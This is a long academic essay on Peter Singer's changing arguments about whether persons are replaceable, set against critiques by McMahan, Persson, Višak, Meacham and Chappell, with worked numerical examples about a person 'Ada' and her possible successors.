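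Ada is safe from replacement by every successor only if fulfilment does nothing except repay effort. But this is the debit view again, with effort in place of preferences. Creating Ben can never raise the score, and it lowers it if any of his efforts fail. Since everyone's efforts sometimes fail, this view also implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

The successor might also take over Ada's journey instead of starting his own. If she leaves a nearly complete dictionary and he finishes it with the remaining 10 units of effort, nobody repeats her work, and there is only one lot of striving for one lot of fulfilment. But Ada has still died, and to explain what is wrong here, Singer would have to say that the fulfilment needed to be hers. He can't show that by adding up striving and fulfilment.

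### At the start, in the middle and near the end

A newborn has set no goals and made no effort, so on the journey model its death wastes no investment of its own, though it may waste the investment of parents who had hoped for years to have a child. Singer accepted this result, since he already held that newborns are not persons.

The result is harder to accept in the case of a six-year-old girl. She is a person, and she has learned to swim and is working hard at reading, but she has put much less into her life than her father has put into his. On the journey model, her death would therefore waste much less. Most people think a child's death is among the worst there are because she has had so little of her life. The journey model nearly reverses this judgement because it measures the loss by what she has put in. It still treats her better than the ledger does, since on the ledger her many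 future disappointments would count in favour of killing her.

The model works best for people in the middle of a career or just starting one, such as the surgeon killed the week before she would have begun work. It is easy to see why her death seems an especially cruel waste, and why a successor who needs another ten years of training doesn't simply make up for the loss.

On the journey model, how bad death is for an old person depends on more than age. A botanist of eighty-five who has spent forty years on a guide to the plants of her region, and needs two more months to finish it, has a great deal at stake. This counts in the model's favour, because a theory based only on remaining years would leave this out. Most people her age have less left to finish, and Singer's remark that death may then be less of a tragedy matches the way many of them talk about it.

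The hardest case for the journey model is a person who has just achieved her goals. Suppose a woman of sixty-eight has brought up her children, retired from a job she loved and published the book she always meant to write. She is healthy and looks forward to twenty years of walking, reading and seeing her grandchildren. If someone kills her now and a successor completes a journey of his own, both will have achieved what they strove for, and no effort will have been wasted. On the argument from wasted effort, she is therefore as replaceable as a newborn, and the least wasteful time to kill people who have begun their journeys is just after they achieve their goals.

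Singer would say that she still wants to go on living, and that this is enough to make killing her wrong. But then her protection rests on an ordinary preference for more life, and Hart said that new preferences could outweigh a preference of that kind. Singer's picture of life as a journey was supposed to replace the debit view as his answer to Hart, but it doesn't answer Hart in this woman's case.

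Singer warned against taking either the ledger or the journey too literally. He thought that at best they suggest ways of thinking about when beings are replaceable, and that nobody had yet found fully satisfactory answers. Taken this way, we can use the journey model to identify a real loss that counting future pleasures would miss, and to explain why that loss grows as people build up their lives, but not as a rule for deciding whether one person's life can make up for another's.

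### Persson's criticism

Persson published *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* two years after the 1993 edition, in which Singer claimed to draw a sharp line between persons and other sentient beings. That claim fits badly with the journey model, in which goals and efforts build up gradually from infancy and fall away in old age. Singer wrote that people are no longer replaceable once the journey has "properly begun", but the metaphor doesn't identify a moment when that happens.

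Persson observes that although Singer explains the total view and the prior-existence view in terms of pleasure, both can easily be restated in terms of preferences. A philosopher who switches from pleasure to preferences therefore still has to decide whose preferences count, and arguments about replacement depend largely on that decision. McMahan reached a similar view thirty years later. He thinks that whether utilitarians have to treat persons as replaceable depends on whether they count benefits to people who would not otherwise exist, and that measuring those benefits in pleasure or in preferences makes little difference.

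Persson also suspected that Singer exaggerated the contrast between classical and preference utilitarians when he claimed that classical utilitarians can explain why killing persons is especially wrong only by pointing to its effects on others. The argument about wasted striving supports Persson. Ten years of tedious training that lead nowhere are a net loss in pleasure as well as in preference satisfaction, so a classical utilitarian can object, without appealing to anyone's fear or grief, to making a successor go through the same ten years.

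### Why Singer went back to the ledger

In the 2011 edition, Singer again answers Hart with the debit view, but his answer no longer uses the picture of life as a journey. Zuolo mainly criticizes the 1993 edition because he considers it Singer's most coherent attempt at a preference-based argument, and he describes the later version as a mixture of preferences and hedonism.

In the 2011 preface, Singer gives a general reason for the change but no particular objection to the picture of life as a journey. He writes that the passages on whether a new being can compensate for another's death left him more philosophically uncertain than anything else in the book. He no longer felt confident that preference utilitarianism could settle the question on its own. He adds that reading a draft of Parfit's *On What Matters* had made him more willing to consider, though not yet to accept, that there are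 ethical truths independent of what anyone desires.

Returning to the ledger let Singer explain again, in his chapter on killing animals, why it is wrong to conceive the miserable child but not to leave the happy one unconceived, why Parfit's second woman should have waited, and why we shouldn't leave later generations a ruined climate. He had rejected the ledger in 1993 because it led to antinatalism when preferences were the only thing he could enter in it. By 2011 he was ready to say that a good life also has value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and he hoped this value would make up for debits like Ben's 10.

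## Value that does not depend on preferences, and how replaceability returns

Singer compared whole universes to test whether the debit view was enough on its own, and he concluded that it was not. In 2011 he added a kind of value that does not depend on preferences. This once again makes happy lives worth creating, but it also allows happiness to be weighed against Ada's wish to live.

### Three universes

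The Nonsentient Universe never contains any sentient life. In the Peopled Universe, several billion self-aware beings lead rich, full lives. They have friends, children and meaningful work, and they learn more about the world. Their literature and music are as good as Shakespeare's and Mozart's. They prevent or relieve many kinds of suffering, but they are mortal and can't satisfy all their desires. In the Happy Sheep Universe, the only sentient beings are sheep with plenty of grass. The lambs play, grow up, have lambs of their own, and then die quickly and without pain.

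It seems obvious to Singer that both inhabited universes are better than the empty one. He stresses that the Peopled Universe is not ours, which may contain more misery than happiness, so a pessimist about actual life can agree with him. He admits that these judgements are so basic that it is hard to find an argument to persuade someone who denies them.

On the debit view, an empty universe scores higher than one with three billion people like Ben, who would leave a debit of 30 billion. A universe of sheep that want only what is in front of them and always get it scores zero, the same as the empty universe and higher than a civilisation with its own Shakespeare.

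Singer could not correct this by asking the inhabitants of the Peopled Universe which universe they would prefer. They would say they were glad to be alive, but he had already told Hare that the preferences of people who might never exist give us no reason to create them. He concluded that when we call the Peopled Universe better, we appeal to a value that doesn't depend on anyone preferring it. This takes him beyond what he calls the minimalist idea of preference utilitarianism, which required only our own preferences and a willingness to put ourselves in other people's places.

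Singer does not settle what has value that does not depend on preferences. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that only desirable states of mind are good in themselves, and took these to be pleasures. Singer mentions that view alongside a broader one on which love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty are also good. His verdict on the sheep suggests that pleasure must have this kind of value, since their lives contain little else that could.

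### Can the two kinds of value be combined?

Jan Narveson, commenting on the extract, denied that there is any value independent of preferences. He wrote that people who would rather have an empty universe have weird preferences but are entitled to them. In *Comments on*, the collected responses to his extract, Singer (2011) answered that Narveson had confused a political right to hold an opinion with the question of whether the opinion is true. That answer is fair, but it only removes an objection, and Singer referred readers to Parfit for a positive case that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants.

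Frey complained that utilitarians had always thought they must choose between pleasure and the satisfaction of desire, and that Singer had simply combined the two. A hedonist will ask why satisfying a desire matters apart from the pleasure it brings. The combination is at least coherent. Suppose Ada wants to go to a concert, and her wish has a weight of 3. Giving her a ticket removes a debit of 3 and also adds the value of her enjoyment. If a dog that had never wanted to hear music enjoyed the same concert, only the enjoyment would count. McMahan reads Singer in roughly this way, as holding that we have two separate reasons to give someone a pleasure she wants and only one if she can't want it.

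Leslie Francis worried that if there is value in bringing people into existence, it seems we should create a great many more of them. Singer replied that this depends on what the value is. If it lay in experiences of solitude in vast wilderness, we might want fewer people. But Singer needs a value that most lives contain and that can make up for their disappointments, and happiness is a much better candidate than solitude. A world with more happy people will usually contain more happiness, at least until it becomes overcrowded.

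### McMahan's dilemma

Singer openly acknowledges a problem with the mixed view. When its two values clash, he writes, "it isn't easy to see how we are to proceed." A theory with only one value avoids this problem because it never has to explain how to trade that value off against another.

McMahan thinks no exchange rate would give Singer everything he wants, so Singer could not solve the problem by supplying one.

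1. Nearly everyone who comes to exist will have some preferences that go unsatisfied.
2. On the debit view, a new person's satisfied preferences add nothing. Other things being equal, then, only preference-independent value, such as happiness, can justify creating her.
3. Suppose preferences have *lexical priority* over happiness, so that no amount of happiness can outweigh any unsatisfied preference. Ben's happiness then can't make up for his disappointments, and it is wrong to create him or almost anyone else.
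4. Suppose instead that happiness can outweigh unsatisfied preferences. Then enough happiness in new lives can outweigh Ada's thwarted wish to live.
5. So either the view implies antinatalism, or persons are replaceable, by many successors if not by one.

Singer hoped to avoid both results. He wrote that combining the two kinds of value lets us move beyond the prior-existence view without having to accept that self-aware beings are replaceable. We need some numbers to see how far the combination achieves this.

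### How many successors it takes

Suppose the rest of Ada's life would contain 40 units of happiness, Ben's whole life would contain 80, and each unit is worth *k* points on the ledger. The score is 40*k* − 15 if Ada lives, and 80*k* − 110 if someone kills her and creates Ben.

Creating Ben when nobody has to die adds 80*k* − 10, which is good if *k* is above 0.125. Replacing Ada with him is better than letting her live only if *k* is above 2.375, which is nineteen times as high. Anyone who sets the rate between those figures can say that it is good to create Ben but wrong to kill Ada to do so. Singer therefore gets the result he wanted across a wide range of rates when there is only one successor.

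The mixed view also solves the bare ledger's problem with Ada's longer and fuller life, which scored minus 105 because of her many later disappointments, against minus 100 for her death. Even if that life contained only 40 units of happiness, any rate above 0.125 would make it better for her to live on the mixed view.

But suppose that killing Ada makes room for *n* successors like Ben. The killing gives the higher score whenever

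*n*(80*k* − 10) > 85 + 40*k*

| Value of a unit of happiness (*k*) | What creating one Ben adds | Successors needed to outweigh killing Ada |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 | no number is enough |
| 0.13 | 0.4 | 226 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 4 |
| 1 | 70 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 190 | 1 |

Lowering the value of happiness raises the number of successors needed to replace Ada. But as long as creating one Ben is good at all, some number of Bens will be enough. To prevent any number of them from replacing her, Singer would have to set the value of happiness so low that it would never be good to create even one.

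Even then, sheep could replace Ada. McMahan notes in passing that a large number of well-off animals could outweigh a person's wish to live if the theory has no rules against killing. Suppose a sheep's life contains 5 units of happiness and leaves no preference unsatisfied. At a rate of 1, 26 sheep are enough to justify killing Ada. At a rate of 0.1, creating Ben makes things worse, so no number of Bens can replace her, but 179 sheep can because they add no debits. Singer's position is therefore somewhat worse than the dilemma suggests, because a very low rate implies antinatalism about people and still leaves Ada replaceable, and only strict lexical priority protects her completely.

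The mixed view was supposed to explain why new lives can't make good the loss when a person dies. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to exchange one person for sixteen, and it is certainly hard to think of a realistic case in which a private killer could. But a shortage of new lives is a different explanation from the one the mixed view was supposed to provide.

### Caps and thresholds

If large numbers are the problem, an obvious remedy is to cap how much they can count. Suppose that happiness in new lives can contribute at most 140 points, however many people share it. At a rate of 1, this cap protects Ada, because letting her live scores 25 and replacing her with two successors now scores 20. Adding a third successor lowers the total to 10, since the third adds only a debit.

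Now suppose that nobody has to die and we are only deciding how many happy people to create. The first Ben adds 70 points and the second adds 50. The third makes things worse by 10, although his life is exactly as good as theirs. With more than fourteen, the whole population is worse than no population. With several billion people, the Peopled Universe would again be far worse than the Nonsentient Universe. Singer added preference-independent value to avoid that conclusion. He could raise the cap to tens of billions of points, but then it would no longer prevent Ada from being replaceable.

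Another possible limit is that happiness can offset only disappointments in the same life. Ben's happiness could then make up for his own disappointments but not for what happens to Ada, who gets none of it. This is appealing because people think of a good life as making up for its own bad patches. But it works only if any happiness beyond what offsets Ben's disappointments counts for nothing, since otherwise enough of it would outweigh Ada's loss. If this surplus counts for nothing, the Peopled Universe is only as good as the empty one, and Parfit's second woman has no reason to wait for a healthier child, just as on Singer's earlier idea of a passing mark for lives.

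Singer could also set a threshold and give lexical priority only to the strongest preferences. Ben's unsatisfied 10 might consist of minor preferences, such as a wish to see Venice, and his happiness could outweigh those, while nothing could outweigh Ada's wish to live. But Ben will die too. Unless he no longer much wants to live by then, his own strongest wish will fail, and no amount of happiness will make up for it. It would then be wrong to create him.

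Some people die old and ready to die, but no parent can guarantee that for a child. If strong preferences have absolute priority, even a small risk of creating one that goes unsatisfied outweighs any happiness the child might have. Singer could say that only preferences thwarted by a killer have this priority, not those thwarted by a virus. But for a preference utilitarian, Ada's wish to live is equally unsatisfied whether a killer or a virus ends her life.

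McMahan suggests a better repair, which drops the debit view. Satisfying a preference would count as good only if the preference already exists or will exist whatever we choose. Such preferences would take priority over happiness, but not absolute priority. Happiness and misery would count in every life, including new ones. On this view, creating Ben is good if a unit of happiness is worth any points at all, and conceiving the miserable child is wrong because of the child's misery. Ada's present preferences score 80 if she lives and minus 100 if she doesn't, so one Ben can replace her only if a unit of happiness is worth more than 4.5 points.

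This protects her much better against replacement by a single successor than Singer's version did. But three successors are enough to make her replaceable at a rate of 1, and twelve are enough at a rate of 0.2, four fewer than before because Ben's disappointed preferences no longer count against him. McMahan accepts that his repair fails when there are many successors, as long as the theory remains purely utilitarian.

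### Singer gives up preferences

Singer did not repair the mixed view. By the time he and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), a defence of Sidgwick's ethics, he had become a hedonistic utilitarian. In *Twenty Questions*, an interview with the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, Singer recalls that he already had doubts about preferences when they began the book. De Lazari-Radek finally persuaded him with her criticism of preference utilitarianism, which drew on her reading of Sidgwick, and her answer to Robert Nozick's experience machine example.

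Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Preference utilitarians can easily explain this. A woman who wants to write a novel doesn't want merely to feel as if she had written one. Hedonists have to say that our reluctance is a poor guide to what is good for us.

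In the interview, Singer says he is more willing than ever to reject everyday moral intuitions, because psychologists have found that many of them have an evolved biological basis. Most people feel strongly that the girl's life can't make up for the killing of the man of forty, so that he isn't replaceable. Singer had looked for a theory that supported this judgment for more than thirty years, but he has less reason to keep looking if he distrusts such feelings.

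If happiness is all that counts, the husband whose wife deceived him for forty years was no worse off than if she had been faithful, provided he was equally happy. Ada's wish to live also no longer counts. Her survival is worth 40 units and Ben's life is worth 80, so replacing her with Ben is a gain of 40. Cleo, whose life would be exactly as good as the rest of Ada's, now fully makes up for Ada's death, whereas on the credit account she fell 100 points short.

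Singer says that the change "eliminates the direct significance" of the distinction between persons and other sentient beings. In a passage Zuolo quotes from their 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer likewise write that self-awareness "is not intrinsically significant" for a hedonist. It may make greater pleasure possible, but presumably greater misery as well. They say killing humans is generally worse than killing animals because of its effects on others, namely the unhappiness of those close to the victim and the anxiety of people who fear they may be next.

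So Singer ended up relying on the indirect reasons he had once found an odd basis for objecting to murder. They don't protect the man of forty, whom nobody misses and whose killing nobody discovers. They also don't always favour humans over other animals, since elephants may grieve for a dead companion and some people die without anyone noticing.

The book discusses replaceability itself only on pages 346 to 348. McMahan calls this discussion "brief and inconclusive", and says he wondered for some time where Singer stood on the question after his conversion. Like Delon, Zuolo thinks hedonism supports replaceability even more clearly than the earlier theory did. The conclusion the book ought to reach is clearer than its discussion. A hedonist who accepts the total view has to treat persons as replaceable in principle, and Singer says in the interview that he leans towards the total view.

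He adds that this means accepting what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Ada's successors therefore needn't be well off. Forty-one people with one unit of happiness each in their whole lives would be enough. In 2011 Singer had said that whether hedonists must prefer the Happy Sheep Universe to the Peopled Universe depends partly on whether they agree with John Stuart Mill about the pleasures of humans and animals. In the interview he rejects Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. That leaves only the quantity of pleasure to compare, so the Happy Sheep Universe would be better if it had enough sheep.

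### What Ada has reason to want

In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) defend *impartial rationalism*, the view that we have most reason to do whatever is impartially best. This view makes it doubtful that a hedonist can say even that Ada has a very strong reason of her own to resist being replaced.

Parfit had objected with a case in which, after a shipwreck, you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. He thought morality gives you only a weak reason to save the stranger, because the outcome would be only slightly better, and that your strong reason to save your own life can override it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that he describes the choice only from your point of view. They say the stranger also has a reason to hope for rescue, and that her reason is stronger than yours if she has more happy years ahead.

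The reply is quite persuasive because the stranger in the shipwreck already exists. But if the happiness of possible people counts in the same way, as it does on the total view, then Ada has most reason to agree to her own replacement. If she ran away from her killer, she would be mistaken about what she has reason to do. Singer and de Lazari-Radek do not draw this conclusion, and they could avoid it by denying that possible people can have reasons to hope for anything. The total view, however, counts Ben's happiness whether or not anybody could have hoped for it.

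### Public rules and secret exceptions

Hedonists can still defend a very strict public rule against killing, using the reasoning Singer applies to torture in the interview. He thinks it would be wrong not to torture one child if that were the only way to save a vast number of others from suffering as much or more. But he considers such cases so improbable that he is glad people have the intuition that torturing a child is always wrong. He would presumably say the same about killing someone to make room for a happier successor.

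However, Singer also believes that some exceptions should be kept secret. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend what Sidgwick called *esoteric morality*, the view that an act can be right if nobody knows about it, even though doing it openly, or urging others to do it, would be wrong. Bernard Williams condemned the idea as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, who ruled by principles they kept from their subjects. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that accepting esoteric morality helps explain how we can have reason to accept consequentialism, the view that consequences decide what is right, while disapproving of some of its implications.

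Zuolo argues that this undermines the rule against killing. He says de Lazari-Radek and Singer have not shown that esoteric principles wouldn't frequently override it. A secret killing frightens nobody, and he thinks neither Singer's preference utilitarianism nor Singer's hedonism has solved this old difficulty. His objection does not rely on the claim that genuine moral principles must be public, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer reject.

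Singer has a good reply to the word "frequently". A secret killer would have to know that nobody will ever find out, that the successor will be happier than the victim would have been, and that the successor can't exist unless the victim dies. The last condition almost never holds for human beings. Someone who wants another happy child to exist can usually help bring one about without killing anybody, and the world then has the would-be victim's happiness as well as the child's. A person who thinks he has found an exception is much more likely to be deceiving himself than to be right.

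This reply implies that secret replacement is a foolish policy for people like us, but it doesn't give a reliable killer any reason to stop if he knows that all the conditions hold. The man of forty might reasonably want more protection than his killer's uncertainty provides. Defending secret exceptions in a philosophy journal is also somewhat odd, since readers who are persuaded have slightly more reason to worry about one another.

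### Pleasure, preference and possible people

McMahan concludes that Singer's conversion does not change what Singer can consistently say about replacing persons, because that depends on whether a theory counts possible people. He suspects that Singer, like most philosophers, assumes that hedonists must count them. The running example supports McMahan if we treat satisfied preferences as good, as he thinks we should.

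| What counts | Whose good counts | Ada lives | Ben replaces her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | everyone's, including possible people's | 40 | 80 |
| Happiness | only Ada's | 40 | 0 |
| Preferences, with credits | everyone's, including possible people's | 120 | 180 |
| Preferences, with credits | only Ada's | 120 | −100 |

Replacing Ada comes out better in the two rows that count Ben and worse in the two that leave him out. Singer tried to avoid this pattern with the debit view, which counts possible people but still scores Ada's survival above her replacement (−15 versus −110). McMahan's claim therefore depends on his case against the debit view.

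The choice between pleasure and preferences affects how good a successor would have to be to replace Ada, but not whether anyone could replace her. Cleo is good enough for a hedonist, but not for a preference utilitarian who counts credits. When Singer stopped basing value on preferences, he lost a real but limited obstacle to replacing persons.

McMahan raises a further doubt about how far we have to count possible people. Singer's main reason for counting them was Parfit's case of the two women. Parfit also thought that our reason to create someone who will live to 80, instead of someone else who will live to 60, is as strong as our reason to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. In all these cases, the same number of people will exist whatever we choose. Replacement is different, because killing Ada and creating Ben adds a person who need not have existed.

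McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Either choice gives somebody sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons for both, and Parfit never said that we do. The example of the two women therefore shows that it can matter which of two possible children we create, but not that creating an extra person can make up for a death. This weakens Singer's case for the total view but does not supply an alternative, because the case of the miserable child still counts against ignoring possible people altogether.

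## Other grounds for holding that persons are irreplaceable

Singer tried to protect persons from replacement by changing what he counted as good, and he stopped trying when he became a hedonist. Other philosophers have argued that people like Ada are irreplaceable without relying on the debit view. Most of their theories rule out replacing her with a single happier successor, but it is much harder to rule out replacing her with a large number of successors.

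### Leaving the successor out

The simplest approach is the prior-existence view, on which killing Ada takes 40 units of happiness from someone who already exists, and Ben's 80 don't count because he will exist only if she dies. Tatjana Višak (2013) develops a utilitarian theory of this kind in *Killing Happy Animals*. She starts by asking why we may kill a pig if we may not kick it. She argues that people who answer by pointing to the happy pigs that farming brings into existence commit themselves to conclusions most of them would reject. Her theory also responds to an old complaint that utilitarians value sentient beings because they add to happiness, when they should value happiness because it is good for those beings. Someone who values Ada's happiness for Ada's sake has no need to replace her with another happy person.

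Ignoring Ben without a reason would be arbitrary. The usual reason is that never existing wouldn't have been worse for him, because there would have been no Ben for it to be worse for. McMahan accepts this. But in the collection that Sebo reviewed, Nils Holtug argues that we can compare existence with non-existence and that people can benefit from coming into existence. If Holtug is right, the killer greatly benefits Ben, and a theory about benefits to individuals needs another reason to leave him out.

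The prior-existence view protects pigs as much as persons. Višak welcomes this, but it means the view doesn't give Singer the distinction he wanted between persons and other animals. Delon observes that most writers either accept replaceability for both groups or deny it for both.

The view also gives no special protection against being replaced by beings who already exist. Višak points out that a dairy cow has to calve every year to give milk, so the calf that takes her place has usually been born before the farmer kills her, and only its survival depends on her death. If Ben were already a baby, and doctors could save him only by killing Ada, his 80 units would count in full against her 40.

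Singer objected to the prior-existence view with the case of a couple deciding whether to conceive a child who would be miserable, and with Parfit's two women, one of whom refuses to take a pill while the other refuses to wait to conceive. McMahan agrees that the two women are a problem for the view, but denies that their case supports replacement, because replacing someone adds a person, whereas the women's choices don't change the number of people. He also rejects the prior-existence view, partly because it ignores the miserable child's suffering when the couple decide whether to conceive.

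### Pairing possible people

Višak later defended a different theory, which Sebo reports under the name "saturating-counterpart person-affecting utilitarianism". The idea of a saturating counterpart comes from Christopher Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. Meacham's own version handles both of Singer's cases.

Meacham holds that we should do as little harm as possible. On his view, an option harms a person by the amount it leaves her below her *peak*, the highest well-being she would have under any option open to us. An option can harm only people who exist if we choose it, and a person's well-being counts as zero under any option where she doesn't exist. A happy child is at her peak simply by existing, so creating her does no harm. Not creating her does no harm either, because she then never exists. Creating a child with a well-being of minus 5 does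 5 units of harm, because her peak is the zero she would score if she never existed.

So far, Parfit's second woman does nothing wrong, because each of her possible children would be at its own peak. Meacham therefore adds a rule for pairing people across outcomes. We pair anyone who exists before the choice with herself, then pair as many of the others as we can, one to one, and compare each pair as if they were the same person. In another of Parfit's cases, a 14-year-old girl could have a child now or wait until she is 21. If the first child would have a well-being of 5 and the second 10, Meacham pairs them and finds that having the child now does 5 units of harm.

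Meacham's view resembles the passing mark that Singer considered in 1993, because a life above zero earns no credit, but it can still explain why the girl should wait. It does so by making the harm of an option depend on what other options are available. If the girl could only have a child now or never, either choice would be permissible, but if she can also wait, having the child now is wrong. This violates a standard principle of decision theory, that adding a third option shouldn't change how the first two compare. Meacham regards this as a powerful objection that he has to answer.

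His theory seems to protect Ada completely. Killing her leaves her 40 units below her peak. Ben has nobody to pair with, so he is at his peak and doesn't affect the total. Ten thousand others like him wouldn't affect it either.

But suppose that if Ada lives, she will have a daughter whose life will contain 30 units of happiness. Neither the daughter nor Ben exists yet, and only one of them ever will, so the rule pairs them. If Ada lives, her daughter will have 50 fewer units than Ben would have had.

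| Harm done | Ada lives | Someone kills Ada and creates Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ada would have no children | 0 | 40 |
| Ada would have a daughter | 50 | 40 |

In the second case, Meacham's theory requires the killing unless someone can persuade Ada to stay childless, which would do no harm. McMahan's point about numbers no longer helps her either, because two people exist whichever option the killer chooses, just as in the case of the second woman.

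In *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, Harney (2023) identifies the problem when he objects that theories that pair different people do not allow for the distinction between harming someone and a mere difference between two people. Ada's 40 is a loss to her, whereas the daughter's 50 is only the gap between her own life and Ben's life, which she could never have had.

Meacham's theory also has a milder version of the ledger's problem with antinatalism. In one of his examples, we can create either nobody or two people, one with a well-being of 5 and the other with minus 5, and he concludes that we should create nobody. The result would be the same with a thousand happy people and one miserable one, because the happy lives can't offset any of the harm to the miserable person.

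### How strong an interest is

McMahan thinks we have a moral reason to create people who will be well off, such as Ben, but that this reason is weaker than our reason to give the same benefit to someone who already has an interest in it. Ada's protection then depends on how strong her interest in her future is.

On McMahan's account, the strength of an interest depends on how good the future benefit would be and on how closely the individual is connected to her later self by things such as memories, desires and character. A newborn has a great deal of good life ahead, but almost its only connection to the adult who will live that life is that they have the same mind. He borrows a case from Bernard Williams to show that even having the same mind counts for something. Suppose that over the next hour someone will erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while leaving your brain conscious,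 and will then torture your body. It still seems rational to fear the torture.

McMahan gives no formula, but the simplest one multiplies the benefit by the person's degree of connection to her later self. Ada has 40 units ahead of her, so if her degree of connection is 0.8, her interest has a strength of 32. Suppose that a reason to create a benefit is a tenth as strong as a reason to give it to someone fully connected to the later self who would enjoy it. Ben's 80 units then count for 8, which is too little to justify replacing Ada with him.

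Suppose a newborn has an incurable condition that will leave it only 20 units of happiness in a short life. If its connection to its later self is 0.1, its interest has a strength of 2, so the reason to create Ben outweighs it when both can't live. McMahan accepts results of this kind. Many people think that a pregnant woman whose foetus has such a condition has a reason to end the pregnancy and conceive another child. McMahan argues that anyone who believes this already accepts that some human beings are replaceable. If they also believe it about a foetus late in pregnancy, then to be consistent they must say the same about a premature baby, who is less developed than that foetus.

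This account avoids several problems with views based on preferences. McMahan's reluctant parent had an interest in the joys of parenthood before he wanted them, and the sleeping baby has an interest although it wants nothing. A contented monk has as strong an interest in his future as anyone with equally good years ahead and equally close ties to them. The account's implication for a woman in the early stages of dementia is harder to accept. She may have pleasant years ahead, but she will remember little of her present life in them, so on this account her interest in them is weak for the same reason as the newborn's.

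The account fails when the numbers are large enough, because a stronger reason is still finite. Four Bens count for 32, the same as Ada, so five outweigh her. If reasons to create people were a hundredth as strong instead of a tenth, it would take 41. McMahan thinks any utilitarian who gives some weight to new lives will face this problem, and it is one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism.

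### What a constraint adds

McMahan's remedy is a *deontological constraint*, a limit on what people may do even when doing it would have better results. One such constraint forbids killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed, as a murderous attacker might. It applies to what each of us does, not to how many killings there are in the world, so under it we can't justify killing Ada just by showing that her death would prevent two other killings. We could if the constraint meant only that killings are extremely bad.

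A constraint therefore avoids the dilemma in Singer's mixed view, where giving Ada's wish to live absolute priority would make it wrong to create Ben. Ben's parents don't kill anybody by having him, so the constraint against killing, however strong, gives them no reason to remain childless. The constraint also lets McMahan distinguish a killer from a virus, which preference utilitarians couldn't do.

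McMahan holds that the strength of the constraint varies with the victim's moral status, which in turn varies with psychological capacities. On his view, newborns and many animals can therefore be replaceable even though they have interests. He needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't give a brilliant woman more protection than her slower brother. He could say that everyone above a certain level of capacity has equal status, but then status would stop varying with capacities just where further variation would have unwelcome implications for his view.

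McMahan doesn't think any constraint is absolute. He grants that replacing a person might be permissible in principle in extreme conditions, and says it may be enough if it is "never in fact permissible in practice". A hedonist could say something similar, because almost no real killer could know that the successor will be happier and can't exist unless the victim dies. If a killer did know these things, though, a hedonist would have to permit killing the man of forty so that the girl could exist. McMahan would still consider the killing clearly wrong, because one happier life comes nowhere near overriding the constraint.

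So McMahan's claim justifies what most people wanted to say about the original case, and it doesn't depend on the killer's ignorance. But it doesn't guarantee that killing one person to create others would be wrong however many were created. Suppose the constraint adds 10,000 to Ada's 32. If each Ben still counts for 8, then 1,255 Bens override it. Replacement is therefore ruled out in practice only as long as nobody can bring that many people into existence by killing one.

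McMahan could strengthen the protection by denying that reasons to create people can ever override the constraint. A father who has promised to be at his daughter's recital may break his promise to save a life, but no number of pleasant dinner invitations would justify breaking it. Similarly, we might be allowed to kill one person to save a city, but never to create new people, however many. McMahan would then have to explain why the reason to create good lives can never override the constraint, although he thinks it is a genuine reason.

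A constraint against killing also has little bearing on letting people die. Suppose Ada will die unless a doctor cures her, and the doctor knows that five Bens will come to exist if Ada dies. Withholding the cure would not be killing her, so only Ada's interest counts against it, and on the earlier figures five Bens outweigh that interest. A constraint can therefore make it wrong to kill Ada even if new lives can make up for the loss when she dies.

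### Valuing each person separately

The complaint that utilitarians treat people as receptacles may be about utilitarians' attitude to people, not what they would do. Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* (2015) that utilitarians can answer this complaint without giving up utilitarianism.

Chappell imagines Connie, a consequentialist with two poisoned people in front of her and enough antidote for one. Because total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake, because she cares only about the total and treats each person as a means to it. She ought to want each of them to live, for that person's own sake. She would then be torn instead of indifferent, though she would still have no stronger reason to save one than the other. On Chappell's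 version of utilitarianism, each person's welfare is a separate good that matters in itself.

In a later post, *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) responds to an objection from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Lazar doubts that anyone could value total welfare for its own sake and individual welfare only as a means, because the total just is everybody's welfare taken together. Chappell's example of a foot massage in *Value Receptacles* suggests how someone could. If a massage would be equally pleasant on either foot, you don't feel torn about which to choose. You want the pleasure, and either foot will do, even though the pleasure in one foot is part of your total pleasure and not a cause of it. Connie thinks of people in the same way as you think of your feet in this example.

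None of this stops Connie from replacing Ada with Ben. A reformed Connie would think of Ada's 40 and Ben's 80 as separate goods, find the second larger, and kill Ada with regret. Chappell says that a benefit to one person can outweigh a smaller harm to another without cancelling it, and that the harm remains regrettable for the victim's sake. Leslie Francis drew the same distinction when she questioned Singer's ledger. Chappell also grants that critics may still think utilitarians reach the wrong verdicts about what to do. Chappell (2025) later argued, in *Separate people have independent value*, that we fully respect the separateness of persons only if we think it five times as bad for five people to be tortured to death as for one. If five Bens also have five separate values, this way of respecting persons strengthens the case for replacing Ada.

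*Value Receptacles* does contain a modest obstacle to replacement. Chappell suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans and projects, and that this could outweigh the gain from a slightly happier substitute. This would count against replacing Ada with Cleo, whose life would be only as good as the rest of Ada's, but not against replacing Ada with someone much happier.

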